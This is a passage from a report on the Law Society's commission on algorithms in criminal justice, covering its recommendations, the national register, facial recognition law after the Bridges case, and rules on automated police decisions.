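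Veale is listed as a contributor and cites his own papers throughout. Delacroix's work is the main source for the worry that prediction could stop the law from developing, although Veale also cites the barrister Jacob Turner's view that democratic processes can update laws as morals change. Veale and Delacroix were leading experts in a small field, and it would have been odd to ignore their research, but on those points the commission was relying partly on the work of people involved in it.

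### What volunteers could not supply

Because taking part was voluntary, the commission learned most about the forces that were willing to talk. Durham sent its chief constable and had worked with outside academics on HART, and as a result Durham was heavily criticised. Avon and Somerset Police scored around 250,000 people, about twenty times as many as HART ever assessed, but no one from that force is listed as a contributor. The force had not published the variables in its models or any evaluation of them, and Veale could not establish whether or how it used its models of potential victims.

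A power to demand documents might have answered those questions, but only where officials had collected the information. In July 2016, for example, the Police National Database held 16.6 million images that facial recognition software could search, but the Home Office had no record of how many showed people the police had never charged.

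## What the commission recommended and what became of it

The commission found few explicit standards and little openness, and it rejected a common excuse for both, that the technology was too new for anyone to assess. Veale calls this a myth. Multidisciplinary teams could test whether a system worked and what side effects it had, but many public bodies did not employ the people to do it.

The commission made 30 detailed recommendations in six groups: seven on oversight, seven on data protection, five on procurement, four on lawfulness, four on public bodies' ability to understand the algorithms they use, and three on equality and information rights. Some needed little more than a commitment, while others needed an Act of Parliament.

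The publicity reduced all this to seven points, which UKAuthority's *Law Society commission identifies ‘window of opportunity’ for algorithm-based justice* lists as oversight, transparency, equality, human rights, human judgement, accountability and ownership. The last point, that public bodies should own software instead of renting it, is not among the 30 recommendations. The commission had said that public bodies should never outsource value-laden decisions, such as how to define the problem or which errors matter most, but a police force could rent software and still make those decisions itself. UKAuthority also reported a call for a "statutory" register, though the recommendation did not specify a basis in law.

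### The national register

At the first evidence session in July 2018, Bickerstaff, the technology lawyer who had changed his mind about regulation, proposed a central public register of the algorithmic systems used in justice, kept by an independent body. According to UKAuthority, he argued that public scrutiny would make developers think harder about the consequences of their products, and that public bodies could no longer use confidentiality as an excuse. But he opposed requiring approval before a system went into use, saying that it would be slow and expensive and that the approving body would probably know less than the developers.

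The commission recommended a register but not licensing. The idea probably came from the hearing, although Veale doesn't credit Bickerstaff with it. The commission added a good deal to it. Each entry would give standard facts about a system, including any audits for discrimination, the operating procedures and the data used to train and test it. Researchers and journalists would get secure access to the systems themselves. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a new government advisory body, could run the register.

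The register would also cover systems that use no personal data. A map that forecasts burglaries may contain only places and times, so data protection law may not apply when an officer consults it. But the map can still lead police to send more patrols to one neighbourhood than another.

The government's nearest equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies describe a tool, its purpose and how staff use it. Hansard (2021) records the ministerial statement on the first version, which officials planned to pilot and revise. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes the standard's later extension across central government. The published records resemble the standard entries the commission wanted.

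The standard does not bind police forces. A minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* that it is mandatory for government departments as a matter of policy, but only recommended for the wider public sector. Another speaker listed police forces among the bodies it leaves out. The mandate should therefore cover the Ministry of Justice's reoffending score, but it would not have required Durham to publish anything about HART.

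In Public Law Project's *ATRS joint letter* (2024), campaigners asked the government to make following the standard a legal duty. Lord Clement-Jones, who had testified to the commission, introduced a private member's bill that would make public authorities assess the impact of their systems and adopt transparency standards. UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* still listed it as a bill in May 2026. In a letter after a debate on the bill, the UK government reported 14 new records and argued that the existing policy was enough.

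In its January 2026 white paper on police reform, the Home Office promised a public registry of the AI that police forces use. The registry is closer to the commission's proposal than the transparency standard is, because it is meant for the police. But a registry limited to "AI" could leave out simpler scores and hand-built databases.

Any police register also depends on suppliers, because a force that has bought a "sealed box" cannot describe what is in it. *The UK Algorithmic Transparency Standard*, a study of police views, recommends that procurement contracts require suppliers to disclose how their tools work, what data they use and how well they perform. The commission had asked for a procurement code with legal force, partly because such terms are hard to obtain once a force has signed a contract.

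### A lawful basis for facial recognition

The commission wanted the lawful basis of every algorithmic system declared in advance. Its main concern was live facial recognition. Scanning faces can interfere with the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and any interference must be "in accordance with the law". That requires that people can find the rules and foresee roughly how the police will apply them.

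The Home Office said the trials fell under data protection law, a code of practice for surveillance cameras and general human rights principles. Veale objected that none of these dealt specifically with facial recognition. Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 allows the police to process biometric data without consent only where strictly necessary, and he also doubted that scanning crowds with unproven software could meet that test.

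The photographs behind the technology raised a similar problem. In 2012 the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police's policy on keeping custody photographs was unlawful, and told the force to revise it within "months, not years". In 2017 the government gave people without convictions the right to ask for their photographs to be deleted. A year later, 67 people had applied and 34 had succeeded, and the national database held about 12.5 million searchable images. The commission wanted databases to distinguish suspects from convicted offenders, victims and witnesses, as Part 3 already requires where possible.

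Ed Bridges's case against South Wales Police tested the legal argument. He lost in the High Court in September 2019, but the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on 11 August 2020. The judges held that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. They also found that the force's data protection assessment was deficient, and that the force had breached its equality duty by never taking reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier's wish to keep its methods confidential did not excuse this failure.

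The judgment supported much of what the commission had said. Veale had argued a year earlier that failing to test for bias could breach the equality duty. But Bridges began his case before the report existed, so the agreement is not evidence that the commission influenced the court.

The ruling also left the police considerable discretion. The court did not ban facial recognition or require a new Act of Parliament, and it rejected Bridges's argument that the force's use of the technology had been disproportionate. Clearer local policies, combined with existing law, could supply the missing rules, so each force could write many of them itself.

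Kit Malthouse, then policing minister, suggested leaving courts to test new police technology because legislation could "stifle innovation", Computer Weekly (2022) reported. Carole McCartney, a law professor, had told the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee that relying on the courts was slow and damaged public trust. Her argument is stronger, because courts can rule only on cases that someone can afford to bring.

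Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE testified in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) that the 43 territorial forces were writing their own policies on live facial recognition. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for facial recognition and similar technologies. Until legislation follows, the police rely on the mixture of general law and local policy that the Court of Appeal described.

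### Automated decisions and human involvement

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers most other uses of personal data, requires an organisation that makes a significant decision entirely by computer to give "meaningful information" about the logic involved. Part 3 contained no such duty, as Edwards had pointed out at the first session. The police could refuse to confirm that they held any data about a person. That person could then ask the Information Commissioner to check whether the processing was lawful.

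The commission accepted that some disclosures would harm investigations. It wanted the police to explain the logic of their algorithms by default and withhold it only for a good reason. In those cases, the Information Commissioner could examine the logic instead.

A second gap affected far more decisions. Part 3 restricted significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the police make few decisions without human involvement. It was unclear whether the rule still applied when software picked someone out and an officer stopped them. The safeguards might not have applied even if the officer approved every recommendation without thinking.

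Liberty told the commission that there was little evidence that people could meaningfully supervise algorithms. Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch wanted the law to treat a decision as automated if it lacked meaningful human input. European regulators had already advised that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the result, but the government declined to put this in the 2018 Act. The commission recommended that Parliament specify what kind of human input counts as meaningful. French law went further, with protections that also apply when an algorithm only contributes to a decision.

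The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adopted the narrower approach. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act does not fully define meaningful involvement, and ministers can make regulations on which cases qualify. Even so, the test is close to what the commission requested. The new rules took effect in February 2026.

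The same Act loosened the restriction itself. Previously, the police could not make a significant decision solely by computer unless a law required or authorised it. That condition now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as biometrics or ethnic origin. For other decisions, the police must tell the person affected about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The police can set these safeguards aside for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

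Louise Hooper, a barrister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that campaign groups think the Act weakened existing protections. For policing, the criticism is partly right. The Act improves the definition and adds safeguards on paper, but it also gives the police more freedom to automate. It does not copy the GDPR's wording on the logic of a decision into Part 3, so it only partly closes the gap Edwards identified.

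Lefley also pointed out that people have a right to information about a fully automated decision, but no equivalent right when AI contributes to a decision that a person makes. For example, if a custody officer sees a high risk score, considers it properly and refuses someone a place on a rehabilitation scheme, the officer's involvement is meaningful. The safeguards therefore do not apply, and the person refused may never learn that there was a score. If the officer merely approved the score, the safeguards should apply, but the person would need to know about the software to claim them.

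### Two levels of explanation

Most witnesses favoured some transparency, but they disagreed about what it could achieve. Edwards warned of a "transparency fallacy", the belief that giving individuals explanations will control a system in which they have little power. She compared it to the idea that people protect their privacy by reading notices and clicking "agree". A suspect with no lawyer may be unable to use even a perfect explanation.

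Lavy objected instead that requiring every component of a justice decision to be explainable would rule out the vast majority of machine learning methods of the time. He also feared that explanations would make systems easier to game. Veale accepts that gaming is a real risk but thinks people often overstate it compared with the harm that secrecy does to trust.

The commission responded by asking for explanations at two levels. The first would help a person decide whether a particular result was justified and whether to go to court. The second would let outsiders examine how the whole system worked and whom it affected. Veale gives priority to collective oversight because individual rights are unlikely to help much when the state is so powerful and legal aid is shrinking.

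HART shows why one level is not enough. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Harkens 2019) reports that the tool combined the votes of 509 decision trees. Suppose 230 trees voted "high risk", 229 "moderate" and 50 "low". Someone who learned of this split would know that the result was extremely close and might ask an officer to reconsider, but they would not learn that the designers had deliberately made the tool lean towards higher risk in borderline cases. This policy choice affected everyone the tool assessed, and outsiders could challenge it only if they could examine the design.

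This does not fully answer Lavy, because the commission still said that systems "must" be able to explain each decision, without defining how complete the explanation had to be. Veale notes that researchers had no agreed definition or test of a good explanation. Lavy is right that requiring a full account of the model's workings would exclude many systems, but a vote count and a list of the main factors might be enough if the explanation only has to provide enough information to question the result.

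In 2021, Delacroix told the House of Lords committee that designers can choose to build machine learning systems that people can question and correct. She said research on such systems was more advanced in medicine because doctors had made clear they were uncomfortable relying on tools they could not question. Police forces could make the same demand when they buy software, but they have less reason to, since the person who most needs the explanation is usually the suspect.

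The commission also wanted civil society groups to be able to bring data protection complaints without an affected individual's authorisation, to make collective oversight effective. The government reviewed the idea and rejected it in 2021. A group that found a biased system through a register would therefore still need a willing complainant, or the money and legal standing to bring its own case.

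### Influence and resemblance

The lord chancellor, David Gauke, attended the conference where the Law Society published the report, according to Law Gazette. But when the House of Lords committee asked Delacroix in June 2021 whether the government had responded, she said it had not, as far as she was aware.

Delacroix's evidence is the clearest documented link between the commission and a later inquiry. She testified at the committee's first hearing on new technologies and presented the register as the report's most important recommendation for involving the public. She also went further than the report, which had proposed a list of facts about each system. She wanted the systems themselves deposited in a national repository and audited regularly, along with a national accreditation scheme. She said the justice system should not use a product if its supplier would not allow this. That is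 close to the prior approval that Bickerstaff had opposed.

The Justice and Home Affairs Committee published *Technology rules* in March 2022. The peers called for a new national body and a mandatory register, with penalties for refusing to comply, according to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*. Delacroix had asked for much of this, but she was one of many witnesses. The Public Law Project points out that the committee cited the Project's evidence on secrecy. The peers could also build on the government's transparency standard.

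The government largely rejected the peers' findings, claiming that "a comprehensive network of checks and balances" already existed, Computer Weekly reported. It refused to create the national body or a certification scheme. In a debate that November, a minister said the government was "not presently persuaded" by the overall recommendations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Technology Rules* (2022).

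The link to the transparency standard is much weaker. MPs had asked for a list of government algorithms before the commission existed, and the government had replied by encouraging openness "where possible", as UKAuthority reported. Policy Connect, a cross-party think tank, says the standard was one of its key recommendations and that a member of its staff proposed the idea at official roundtables. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation also recommended compulsory transparency in 2020. The commission may have added to the pressure, but there is no direct evidence that its proposal led to the standard. It also cannot take sole credit for the "meaningful human involvement" test, since European regulators had used similar language before it began work.

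Adams Bhatti, who created the commission, has continued to work on the subject. In 2025 she and Lefley published a framework for AI in the justice system with JUSTICE, whose director had been a guest commissioner.

The Law Society's position has become more general. Its policy adviser Janis Wong told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025 that regulation should rest on principles such as fairness, accountability and explainability. She warned that too broad a definition of AI could cover "more traditional machine learning" and low-risk tools, whereas the commission had deliberately chosen a broad definition. When the committee asked each witness for two recommendations, one of Lefley's was mandatory transparency records for all public bodies. Wong asked the government to draw on the legal profession's expertise and to lead international discussions on human rights and AI.
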